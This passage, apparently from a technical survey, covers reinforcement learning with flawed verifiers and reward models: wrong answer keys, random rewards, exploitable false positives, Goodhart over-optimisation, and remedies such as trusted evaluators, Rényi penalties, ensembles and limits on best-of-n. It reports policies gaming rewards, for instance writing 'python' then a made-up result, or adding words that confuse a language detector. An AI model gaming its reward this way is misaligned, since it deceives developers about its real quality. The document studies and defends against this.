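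A policy can also learn to avoid systematic false negatives. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, 2026) trained two models on arithmetic with a verifier that rejected every answer written in English, which at first included nearly all the right answers. The Qwen model switched to Chinese, while the OLMo model added repeated English words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic, but later than they would have with a correct verifier.

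### Training on wrong answer keys

When the answer key for a question is wrong, the verifier gives full reward to outputs that match the key's mistake and none to correct outputs. Suppose a policy gives ten answers to this question, of which five are correct, three match the wrong key and two are wrong in other ways. The verifier accepts none of the five correct answers and three of the five wrong ones, so J for this question is 0 − 0.6 = −0.6, even if J over the whole dataset is high.

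Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, measured the cost of such labels. They started from a dataset that an earlier study, *Spurious Rewards* (2025), had built from Qwen2.5-Math-7B's own wrong answers to mathematics problems. That study had reported that training only on wrong labels brought the model within 5% of the MATH-500 accuracy it reached with correct ones. Zhu and Kang suspected that some of the "wrong" labels were right, and checked them as follows:

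1. The language model GPT-5 Pro listed all the valid answers to each problem.
2. A program compared each supposedly wrong label with the list.
3. A GPT-5 judge looked for matches that the program had missed, for instance because of formatting.
4. The researchers inspected 100 results by hand, added any errors they found to the judge's instructions, and repeated the check on a new sample.

They removed 16.4% of the labels. More than half of those labels were for problems with several valid answers, where the original key listed only one. The last sample of 100 contained no errors.

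With wrong labels on all 12,769 remaining problems, the model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than with correct labels, and 10.0 points lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC, two sets of competition problems. The average drop in score grew with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%. During training, the model received an average reward 149% higher with wrong labels than with correct ones, because it already tended to give those wrong answers.

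Training on wrong labels raised the model's accuracy on a single attempt, even though J was negative. The labels probably contributed little to this gain, because rewarding the model for putting its final answer in a box, whether or not it was right, raised accuracy at least as much. When the model had several attempts at each problem, the share of problems it solved was up to 6.1 points lower than before training.

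Zhu and Kang also tried five modified algorithms on data with wrong labels for half the problems, including the forward correction, which they gave the true noise rate. None of the five beat ordinary GRPO by more than 2 points on every benchmark, and all were 3.1 to 7.3 points below training on correct labels. The forward correction's failure is unsurprising, since it amounts to subtracting the same constant from every reward, and no constant can make J positive on the questions with wrong keys.

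Human mistakes had a similar effect. BIRD is a dataset for Text2SQL, the task of turning a question into a database query. Zhu and Kang checked 600 of its training examples by hand and found errors in 372 (62%), which they corrected, with a second researcher checking each correction. They then trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on both versions and tested them on 498 questions with corrected answers. The models trained on the original labels scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower. By Wang's rule of thumb, a gap of about 4.4 points on 498 questions would be significant, so the choice of test questions is unlikely to explain the losses, but the rule doesn't account for random variation between training runs. Models trained on the original labels with the forward correction still scored 5.1 to 16.3 points lower than those trained on the corrected labels.

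### Why other models tolerated wrong labels

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found models more tolerant of wrong labels. Most of their models did about as well with up to 30% of labels wrong as with correct labels. Qwen models continued to improve at mathematics and science with 70% of labels wrong. Llama models, and a Qwen model trained on graph puzzles, did noticeably worse once half the labels were wrong.

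| | Zhu and Kang | Rahman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen2.5-Math-7B for mathematics, five larger models for Text2SQL | Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5-Math and Llama 3 models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters |
| Training questions | 12,769 in mathematics, 600 in Text2SQL | Usually 2,048, each of which the model solved in 1 to 15 of 16 attempts |
| Wrong labels | Qwen2.5-Math-7B's own wrong answers, rechecked; human mistakes | Each model's most frequent wrong answer in 96 attempts, as judged by an automatic checker |

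In mathematics, both studies used wrong answers the model itself had produced, so the type of error can't explain much of the disagreement. They disagree partly because they judged tolerance differently. Zhu and Kang measured how far accuracy fell short of training on correct labels, while Rahman and colleagues emphasised whether the model still improved. A model that gains 20 points with wrong labels and 24 with correct ones has fallen short by 4 points but has still improved.

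Some of the labels counted as wrong in the second study may also have been correct. If the automatic checker made mistakes as often as Zhu and Kang found in their dataset, the nominal 70% share of wrong labels would actually be about 59%. The selection of questions may have helped too. Each model could solve every question some of the time, so even the 30% of questions with correct labels gave GRPO plenty of right and wrong outputs to compare.

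Rahman and colleagues attribute the differences between models to pretraining. In mathematics, Llama's training reward rose almost as quickly with wrong labels as with correct ones, which suggests that the model was memorising answers. A language-model judge also found that Llama's reasoning often did not support its final answer, even when the answer was right.

To test this explanation, they trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, and then fine-tuned it on worked solutions. This version improved more than any other when 70% of the labels were wrong. Fine-tuning on worked solutions without the extra pretraining produced no meaningful improvement at that noise level. But Qwen2.5-Math-7B still lost 9 points in Zhu and Kang's experiment despite its extensive mathematical pretraining, so pretraining reduces the harm from wrong labels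 but doesn't eliminate it.

### The dispute over random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* also reports the result mentioned earlier, that random rewards gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B about three-quarters of the MATH-500 gain from correct rewards, even though random rewards have a J of zero. According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse.

*Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain to clipping. With the usual limit of 20%, one update can raise a word's probability from 0.50 to 0.60, but only from 0.010 to 0.012 for a less likely word. Likely words can therefore gain more than unlikely ones, which could strengthen the model's existing tendencies even if the rewards carry no information. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes its reasoning in a style like computer code, and strengthening this tendency might raise its accuracy.

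Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Exploration vs Exploitation* by training the model on coin-toss rewards with and without clipping. Accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes fell with it, so clipping doesn't seem to be necessary for the gain. They also calculate that the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the part due to clipping. This is weaker evidence, because with random rewards the ordinary part averages to zero, while a small push in a constant direction could add up over hundreds of steps.

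Another explanation is contamination, meaning that the model may have seen the test problems during pretraining. If it did, any training that makes it more confident might bring out memorised answers. The model can complete many MATH-500 problems from their openings, which supports this explanation. Gupta and Joshi also report that the gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, which is newer than the model, and that only correct rewards gave stable gains on an uncontaminated benchmark.

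However, Chen and colleagues found that random rewards also helped a Llama model trained on a stronger reasoning model's outputs. Without clipping, its MATH-500 accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training became unstable. They acknowledge that both the original Llama model and its teacher show signs of contamination on MATH-500, so the result doesn't rule out contamination. But contamination can't be the whole explanation, because a smaller Qwen2.5-Math model that may also be contaminated did not make similar gains.

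Chen and colleagues propose that model strength decides who benefits. In a group of G outputs with n right ones, correct rewards would give the right outputs a total lead over the group average of

n(G − n) / G

Random rewards reduce this lead to zero on average. For 16 outputs, the expected loss is 4 if eight are right but only 1.75 if 14 are right, so random rewards do less damage to a strong model. The loss is smaller only because a strong model has less left to learn from correct rewards. The calculation can explain why a strong model's accuracy is more stable, but not why it rises. Experiments give some support to the idea that stronger models do better with random rewards, since on harder problems Qwen2.5-Math-7B showed no clear improvement from them, while two stronger models made early gains.

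Random labels have a different effect from random rewards. When Zhu and Kang replaced the answers used as labels with random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the starting model's. Outputs rarely match a random label, but if just one output in a group does, it gets a large advantage, as a single output with a flipped reward would. Zhu and Kang also used a learning rate ten times that of Chen and colleagues, which may have made accuracy fall further.

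None of the three explanations accounts for all the results. Even a reward for formatting can raise MATH-500 scores. So to find out what a Qwen model has learned from a verifier's rewards, a developer could train a second copy with random or format-only rewards and compare the two on problems newer than the model.

### Errors that the policy can exploit

To study exploitable errors, Egashira and colleagues needed a task with a perfect verifier that they could add errors to in controlled ways. They chose sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, and trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B on them for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO. Before training, the models got 21% and 16% of the sums right, respectively.

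| Error added to the verifier | Qwen accuracy after training | OLMo accuracy after training |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
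| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning. The exploitable false positives in the last three rows did far more harm. With two of them, accuracy rose and then plateaued, and with the third it collapsed. Repeating the main experiments with three seeds gave the same pattern, as did a model with 32 billion parameters.

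The plateau occurred because GRPO learns from differences in reward between outputs. When the verifier accepted approximate answers, the policy learned to produce them, and after about 50 steps nearly every output earned a reward. The advantages were then almost all zero, so training stopped moving the policy toward exact answers.

"Certainly" and "python" had different effects because the policy learned more than the words themselves. With "Certainly", it mostly began with the word and then did the sum correctly. With "python", it wrote something like a Python program, followed by a made-up result. The verifier rewarded this as fully as a correct calculation, and the policy lost its ability to do the sums.

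A verifier's initial error rate poorly predicted how much its errors would harm training. Egashira and colleagues took a verifier that accepted answers slightly above or below the correct one, and changed it to accept near misses on only one side. The changed verifier initially made fewer errors, but training went worse, perhaps because the rewards now pushed the policy to estimate consistently too high or too low.

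Language-model judges can have exploitable false positives too, because some inputs make them accept wrong outputs.

### Why a trigger's frequency and advantage matter

An error's trigger is the property that sets it off. To predict which triggers do damage, Egashira and colleagues measured before training how often each trigger appears in the model's outputs and what its conditional advantage is. Conditional advantage is the average advantage that a correct verifier would give to outputs containing the trigger. A positive value means that those outputs are right more often than others.

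They then trained OLMo about 60 times, each time with a verifier that accepted any output containing a particular three-word phrase. Four of the phrases show the pattern:

| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

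The two phrases with positive values usually appear in outputs with correct working. Training on right answers makes them more common, and accuracy plateaus once nearly every output contains the phrase. "Reason step by" appeared when the model repeated the instructions instead of answering, so rewarding it led to collapse. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage but was half as common, and rewarding it did no harm.

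Frequency matters because an update can reinforce only what the policy produces. Ignoring GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the initial push towards a trigger is roughly

frequency × (reward for outputs with the trigger − average reward)

If the policy gets 20% of its other outputs right, a trigger in 12.8% of outputs gets a push of 0.128 × 0.70, or 0.089, and a trigger in 5.9% of outputs gets a push of 0.044. By the time the policy gets 80% of its other outputs right, the average reward is much higher, and the push towards the rarer trigger has fallen to 0.011. A rare trigger can therefore fail to spread, because the policy learns to answer correctly first, and the trigger then adds little reward.

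Gupta and Joshi say the damage follows a behaviour's conditional advantage multiplied by its initial frequency. This product helps explain how fast a behaviour spreads, but it doesn't reliably predict final accuracy. "To the result" has the largest product of the four phrases, yet it caused only a plateau. The sign of the conditional advantage matters more for whether accuracy stalls or collapses. The evidence is limited to one training run per phrase, and all the phrases started in 5% to 15% of outputs.

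A policy that never produces a trigger can't exploit it. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the verifier's error of accepting outputs with that word had no effect on it. Triggers that work only some of the time are also less dangerous. When the verifier accepted "python" outputs only half the time, the policies stopped exploiting the word and learned almost normally.

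Training doesn't always amplify a real verifier's false positives. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied MBPP, a set of short programming problems whose tests accept some wrong programs. Gupta and Joshi report that these errors raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.20 points. The errors did not become more common over 800 training steps.

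### What the remedies fixed

Researchers have tested each remedy on only some kinds of error:

| Remedy | Error it was tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting labels by hand | Human mistakes in Text2SQL | Accuracy 5.7 to 12.1 points higher |
| Retraining the judge on its false positives | Judge errors that policies had exploited | Prevented all eight collapses on two datasets |
| Trusted evaluator every 10 steps | Exploitable errors that cause a plateau | Mostly turned the plateau into a delay |
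| Trusted evaluator every 2 steps | The "python" trigger | Prevented the collapse |

Correcting labels removes the errors themselves, but only from the labels someone checks. It may also bring little benefit if the errors weren't affecting what the policy learned. In the MBPP study, repairing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of the expected false positives, according to Gupta and Joshi, but these false positives had barely reduced held-out accuracy.

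Retraining a judge fixes the weaknesses its developers have found. In the study Gupta and Joshi describe, retraining cut the average number of false positives in a training run from 655 to 42. A new search still found weaknesses in the retrained judges, so a policy trained for longer might find them too.

A trusted evaluator doesn't need to know what the trigger is. Egashira and colleagues alternated between the damaged verifier and a perfect one, and in most cases the policy kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct working. Because the damaged verifier then accepted every output, only the steps with the perfect verifier affected training. With the "python" trigger, using the perfect verifier every 10 steps only slowed the collapse.

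How often the trusted evaluator can be used depends on who or what it is. At 256 outputs per step, using it every 10 steps in a 500-step run means checking 12,800 outputs, and using it every 2 steps means checking 64,000. A slow program or an expensive judge could check that many, but careful human graders probably couldn't. Unlike a perfect arithmetic checker, an expensive judge might also have exploitable errors.

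Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that had tested defences against exploitable false positives during training, each on one task or a few models. No study had tested the forward or backward correction against such errors.

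## Over-optimising a learned reward model

When no program can check an output, developers often score it with a reward model. The score is a proxy reward, an imperfect substitute for true quality. Reinforcement learning raises the proxy reward by changing the policy. Best-of-n raises it without any training, by drawing n outputs for each prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. Either method can lead to over-optimisation, which means pushing the proxy reward so high that true quality stops rising or starts to fall. As with the exploitable verifiers above, this happens because some outputs score higher than their true quality warrants.

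### A rare output that scores too high

Suppose a policy answers a certain prompt in one of three ways:

| Output | Probability | True quality | Proxy reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A, a good answer | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B, a mediocre answer | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C, a confident answer with a serious mistake | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Best-of-n picks C if C appears at least once among the n draws, which has probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ. It picks B only if every draw is B, which has probability 0.49ⁿ. Otherwise it picks A.

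| n | Chance of picking C | Expected proxy reward | Expected quality |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 33% | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.64 | 0.47 |

The first few draws mostly replace B with A. After that, little is left to gain, and each extra draw makes C more likely to appear. From n = 19 onwards, the developer would do better to take a single output at random. The proxy reward keeps rising throughout, so the developer can't use it to detect the decline.

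An ordinary accuracy test wouldn't give much warning either. If the developer draws two different outputs at random, the reward model puts them in the right order 92% of the time, because nearly all such pairs consist of A and B. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, explain the mismatch with a formula. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of outputs whose proxy reward is at quantile u, where u = 1 is the top. The expected quality of best-of-n is then

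V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) × n uⁿ⁻¹ du

As n grows, the weight n uⁿ⁻¹ shifts towards the highest-scoring outputs. The top 1% of outputs carries 4% of the weight when n = 4 and 47% when n = 64. Quality can fall as n grows only if Q falls somewhere, meaning that some outputs are worse than lower-scoring ones. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, V either rises and then falls as n grows, only rises, or only falls.

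### The gold-reward experiment

Measuring over-optimisation with human graders is expensive, because someone has to grade outputs at many stages of optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by letting one reward model play the part of the humans. They used models from the GPT-3 series:

1. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as true quality. They called it the gold model.
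2. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, always preferring the one it scored higher. They kept a tenth of the pairs for testing.
3. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the remaining labels.
4. They optimised a policy against each proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning with PPO, and tracked the gold score.

They measured how far optimisation had moved the policy by its KL divergence from the starting model:

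KL = Σ π(y) × log[ π(y) / π₀(y) ]

where π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of output y and π(y) is the new policy's. It is zero if the two are identical, and large if the new policy often produces outputs that the starting model rarely did. For best-of-n, a standard formula gives log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.6 for n = 4, 3.6 for n = 100 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

With d = √KL, these curves fitted the change in the gold score:

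best-of-n: R(d) = d × (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β log d)

Here α describes the initial gains and β how strongly over-optimisation reduces them. In the first formula, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, quality would peak at a KL of 4, or about 150 draws per prompt, and the whole gain would be lost at about 24 million draws. In the second formula, quality peaks where log d = α/β − 1.

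Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. More preference data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Policy size made little difference. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL, with a similar gap between proxy and gold scores.

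Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach a given gold score. KL also grows when a policy changes in ways that affect neither the proxy nor the gold reward, so a higher KL doesn't make reinforcement learning worse. At equal proxy rewards, the two methods were much more similar, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score. KL is therefore a poor way to compare different methods, though it is useful for tracking a single one.

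### Newer models and direct preference methods

The numbers from the GPT-3 experiment are now mainly of historical interest, but later researchers have kept its design. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) studies how the highest attainable gold score depends on the number of comparisons, M, a relationship that Gao and colleagues had not been able to describe cleanly. It uses a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion.

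In their simplified theory, the gain in true quality can't exceed

σ × √( 2 × min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the KL allowed and p is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and the best of that many normally distributed values lies roughly √(2 log 2pM) standard deviations above the average. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation has no more information to exploit. The theory assumes that comparisons reveal nothing about responses outside them, whereas a real reward model generalises, so the formula is better as a guide to the shape of the curve than as a way to calculate a KL limit.

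Aouad and colleagues tested this shape by training proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and scoring 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. A curve of the form a + b√(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the peak gold score, far more than a straight line in M or √M. The fit held when random noise flipped a third of the labels, though for the smallest proxy a curve in log M fitted about equally well. Returns diminish sharply under both curves. If the √(log M) curve continued, going from 300,000 comparisons to 150 million would add only about three-quarters as much as going from 600 to 300,000 did.

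They added comparisons by adding prompts, so the gains may come as much from the variety of prompts as from the number of comparisons. Their second optimisation method reweighted the sampled responses to imitate reinforcement learning, but they did not train a policy. Their fits describe how high quality peaks, but not how fast it falls beyond the peak.

Direct preference methods such as DPO have no separate reward model to exploit, but they learn from the same kind of limited preference data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that these methods over-optimise too. The paper measured the policies' win rates using GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold reward. Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. A quadratic curve in √KL fitted about as well,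 so the results don't single out one formula. Correcting the training objective for answer length did not eliminate over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

### When more selection still helps

Selecting outputs with a higher proxy reward can still improve quality even when the proxy greatly overstates it. Suppose the proxy reward is true quality plus independent noise, both are normally distributed, and the noise averages zero. An output's expected quality is then given by the shrinkage formula used earlier to correct the winner's curse. If quality and noise have the same variance, each extra point of proxy reward corresponds to half a point of quality on average, so the higher-scoring output is still the better choice even though the expected gain is half what the proxy suggests.

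Regression to the mean of this kind can't explain a fall in the gold score, so Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers might always be better in the training data, so the reward model learns to reward length. Optimisation then produces answers so long that extra length no longer improves them, but the reward keeps rising.

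Independent noise can also make selection useless if its distribution has the wrong shape. What matters is the tail, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. Suppose half of all outputs are right, with a quality of 1, and half are wrong, with a quality of 0. An output with proxy reward s is either right with an error of s − 1 or wrong with an error of s, so

odds that it is right = p(s − 1) / p(s)

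where p is the probability density of the error. Here are the chances that an output is right for three error distributions, each with a scale of 1:

| Proxy reward | Gaussian error | Laplace error | Student-t error, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

Gaussian errors become rare so fast as they grow that a very high reward is almost proof of a right answer. An error of 10, for example, is far less likely than an error of 9. With Laplace errors, each one-unit increase in the error reduces its likelihood by the same factor. The Student-t distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Errors of 99 and 100 are therefore almost equally likely, and an extreme reward is evidence of little except an extreme error.

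Gui and colleagues prove that best-of-n follows the same pattern when quality is bounded and the error is independent of it. As n grows, expected quality approaches the maximum with Gaussian errors, levels off with Laplace errors and returns to the average of a random output with heavy-tailed errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that, when quality has no upper limit, selecting ever higher rewards brings unlimited quality if the error's tail is light enough, but no improvement over the average if that tail is sufficiently heavier than quality's.

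Quality doesn't fall below that of a random output in any of these independent-error cases. It can do so only if the errors depend on the output. Suppose that right outputs have Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 1, but wrong ones have a standard deviation of 2. An output with a reward of 3 is then right 45% of the time, and one with a reward of 4 only 14% of the time. Large errors occur mostly in wrong outputs, so selecting the highest rewards mostly selects wrong outputs. In one simulation by Gui and colleagues where quality fell in this way, the proxy still ordered 83% of pairs correctly.

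### Catastrophic Goodhart

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Kwa and colleagues use "catastrophic Goodhart" for a policy that gets an arbitrarily high proxy reward but is no better than the starting model. They show that if proxy errors are heavy-tailed, such policies can exist at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model, so a KL penalty doesn't exclude them.

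The construction makes a few outputs with extreme rewards slightly more common. If outputs with an original probability of q come to make up a share a of the policy's outputs, and a is small but much larger than q, the cost is approximately

KL ≈ a × log( a / q )

Suppose the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t³. One output in a billion then has an error above 1,000. These errors average 1,500, so raising their share to 1% adds about 15 to the average reward, with a KL of only 0.16. If the policy instead uses errors above 100,000, a share of 0.01% adds the same 15 points with a KL of 0.0025. The developer would see a large gain in reward and a KL near zero, while 99.99% of the outputs stayed the same. With Gaussian errors, adding even 10 points this way would require a KL of about 500 using errors above 100, and about 5,000 using errors above 1,000.

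Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors and true quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the quality of the best policy without limit. They acknowledge that the independence assumption seems false in practice.

The theorem also doesn't show that training would find these low-KL policies. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL would grow together. They looked for heavy tails in two reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, by scoring thousands of random or model-written texts. The rewards mostly looked light-tailed, though one test with random text was ambiguous. They then searched for texts with unusually high rewards. A policy that produced the best one 1% of the time would have had a KL of 13.35 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03.

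The danger is therefore possible in principle but unproven for ordinary reward models. A bounded or light-tailed reward would rule out the catastrophic case but wouldn't prevent over-optimisation in general. In the three-output example, all the rewards lie between 0 and 1, yet the best-of-100 policy is still much worse than the starting model.

### Why best-of-n is less exposed

Best-of-n can't raise probabilities as much as the construction requires. It can pick an output only if that output appears among the n draws, so it can make an output at most n times as likely. To produce the one-in-a-billion outputs 1% of the time, a developer would need about 10 million draws for every prompt.

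Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) bound the expected reward of best-of-n sampling in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. If the chance of a reward above t falls roughly as exp(−t^θ), the expected reward grows no faster than the order of (log n)^(1/θ), where n is the number of draws. The tail is heavy when θ is below 1. With θ = 0.5, going from 100 draws to 10,000 roughly quadruples the bound. The expected reward still can't become arbitrarily large at a fixed n, although it can at a fixed KL divergence.

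This limit applies to the proxy reward and doesn't guarantee true quality. Gui and colleagues show that, with heavy-tailed errors, best-of-n still returns to the quality of a random output if n is large enough. How soon the decline begins depends on how heavy the tail is. In their simulations, quality began to fall within 512 draws for Student-t errors with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, but was still rising at 512 draws with 30 degrees of freedom.

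Best-of-n also depends only on the order of the rewards. If a developer raised every positive reward to the eighth power, a few outputs would dominate reinforcement learning, but best-of-n would select the same outputs as before.

### KL penalties and early stopping

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty worked like early stopping, by limiting how far the policy moved from its starting point. The gold score depended only on that distance, not on the strength of the penalty. At a given KL, the penalty raised the proxy reward without measurably improving the gold score. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

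Zhang and colleagues propose replacing KL with Rényi divergence:

D_α = [ 1 / (α − 1) ] × log Σ π(y)^α × π₀(y)^(1 − α)

where α, the order, is greater than 1. Large increases in an output's probability count much more heavily here. For the two policies that gained about 15 points of reward above, KL fell from 0.16 to 0.0025 as the outputs became more extreme. With α = 2, the Rényi divergence rises from 11.5 to 16.1, so the strategy no longer becomes cheaper.

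To test this, they used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model against a 0.5-billion-parameter proxy reward model, with a stronger reward model as the gold standard. They made the proxy's rewards heavy-tailed by raising them to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping their sign. With a KL penalty, the gold score rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, it typically rose and levelled off. The same difference appeared when they trained a policy to exploit a reward model with strings of tokens that can be nonsense to a reader.

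These experiments support the mechanism, but the comparison may overstate the benefit of Rényi divergence. The researchers gave every penalty the same weight, and a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is at least as large as KL for the same pair of policies. Part of the benefit could therefore come from a stronger penalty. A fairer test would tune the weight of each penalty separately and compare the best gold scores.

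Early stopping requires measuring true quality, because the proxy reward keeps rising after true quality peaks. A developer could have people grade outputs from several checkpoints and stop when the grades stop improving. Predicting the peak from early results is harder. Gao and colleagues did so for best-of-n, but they had a gold model that could score every output. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that for general-purpose AI nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and they call for a principled limit on optimisation. The three-output example shows one reason for caution, since a sample of 20 outputs has a 67% chance of containing no C and would then make selection look safe.

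Retraining the reward model on fresh human labels during training could postpone the peak. If a developer divides the distance d into k equal stages and retrains before each one, Gao and colleagues' curve predicts an extra gain of

β × d × log k

Four stages would add about 1.4βd. This prediction assumes that α and β stay the same after each retraining and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues did not test the prediction.

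### Ensembles and pessimistic scores

An ensemble scores each output with several reward models. Averaging their scores reduces the errors that differ between models but leaves the errors they share. If each of k models has an error variance of σ², and any two models' errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error is

σ² × [ ρ + (1 − ρ)/k ]

If reward models are equally noisy and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, averaging five models reduces the error variance by 40%, and adding more can never reduce it by more than half. Optimisation makes this worse because it favours outputs that still score too high after averaging, which are the ones that several models overrate together. Models trained on the same preference data are likely to share such errors.

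Pessimistic scoring uses the disagreement between models as well as their average. A simple version is

pessimistic score = average score − c × standard deviation of the scores

where c sets the degree of caution. Suppose three reward models give these scores to outputs A and C from the earlier example:

| Output | Scores | Average | Average minus one standard deviation |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| A | 0.60, 0.62, 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
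| C | 0.50, 0.64, 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.50 |

C still has the highest average score, but A has the highest pessimistic score, because the models' scores for C differ more. If all three models had given C a score of 0.64, C would have ranked first by both measures. Pessimism can be harmful when the models are right, since an unusual but excellent output may lose to a familiar one.

Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which ensembles or pessimistic adjustments reduced over-optimisation. One of them, by Eisenstein and colleagues in 2023, is subtitled "reward model ensembles mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Gui and colleagues describe a different kind of pessimism for best-of-n, a 2025 method called InferenceTimePessimism. It replaces the choice of the top scorer with a more cautious rule, designed so that extra draws don't lower quality. They couldn't compare their own method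 with InferenceTimePessimism because their data lacked the probabilities it needs.

### Choosing n from labelled outputs

For best-of-n, the most direct remedy is to stop at a good n. In 2025, Khalaf and colleagues proposed HedgeTune, a tuning method for cases where quality rises to a single peak and then falls. It builds on the same formula for V(n) as Gui and colleagues' work. A developer who has gold labels for a pool of outputs can estimate Q, calculate the expected quality at each n up to the size of the pool, and choose the n with the highest expected quality.

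Gui and colleagues add a test for whether a limit is needed at all:

1. The developer collects many outputs per prompt, with gold labels and proxy rewards, and divides the data into two halves.
2. On the first half, a program calculates the tail excess, which is the average quality of the top-scoring outputs minus the average quality of all outputs.
3. If the tail excess is negative, the program chooses the n with the highest quality on the first half. Otherwise it leaves n alone.
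4. The developer measures the effect of the limit on the second half, so that the winner's curse doesn't inflate the result.

They applied this to 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 outputs per prompt and the top four for the tail excess. It was negative in 6 of the 65 combinations, all of them on MBPP+, a set of programming problems. Four of the reward models did clear damage there:

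| Reward model | Best n | Accuracy lost between the best n and n = 32 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Eurus-RM-7B | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Starling-7B | 1 | 16.5 points |
| InternLM2-7B | 1 | 17.1 points |
| Nemotron-340B | 1 | 7.6 points |

For the last three, any selection was worse than picking a program at random. Kwa and colleagues' tail tests also used a 7-billion-parameter Starling model, the larger of their two reward models. Its rewards for ordinary text looked light-tailed, so light tails on one kind of output offer little protection on another.

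Limiting n raised accuracy by an average of 9.2 points in the six combinations with a negative tail excess, and by 0.85 points over all 65. A softer rule, which picks at random but favours high-ranked outputs, did about as well. In these data, reward models that ranked badly among the top outputs mostly ranked badly elsewhere too, and a reward model's ordinary accuracy in ranking pairs predicted where limiting n would help almost as well as the tail excess did. The difference between the two predictors was within the margin of error.

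Both warnings would fail in the three-output example. The reward model ranks 92% of pairs correctly, and the eighth of outputs it scores highest has an average quality of 0.82, compared with 0.74 overall, because A makes up most of that eighth. But best-of-32 has an expected quality of only 0.66. Best-of-n depends mainly on the top 1/n of outputs, so a check for n = 32 has to cover roughly the top 3%. For n = 1,000, a developer would need labelled outputs from the top 0.1%, and Gui and colleagues show that no pool can rule out a decline at values of n larger than the pool.

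## How to choose and check the evaluator

Developers usually compare evaluators by how often each agrees with gold labels, but the one that agrees most often isn't the best for every use.

### Four measures with four different winners

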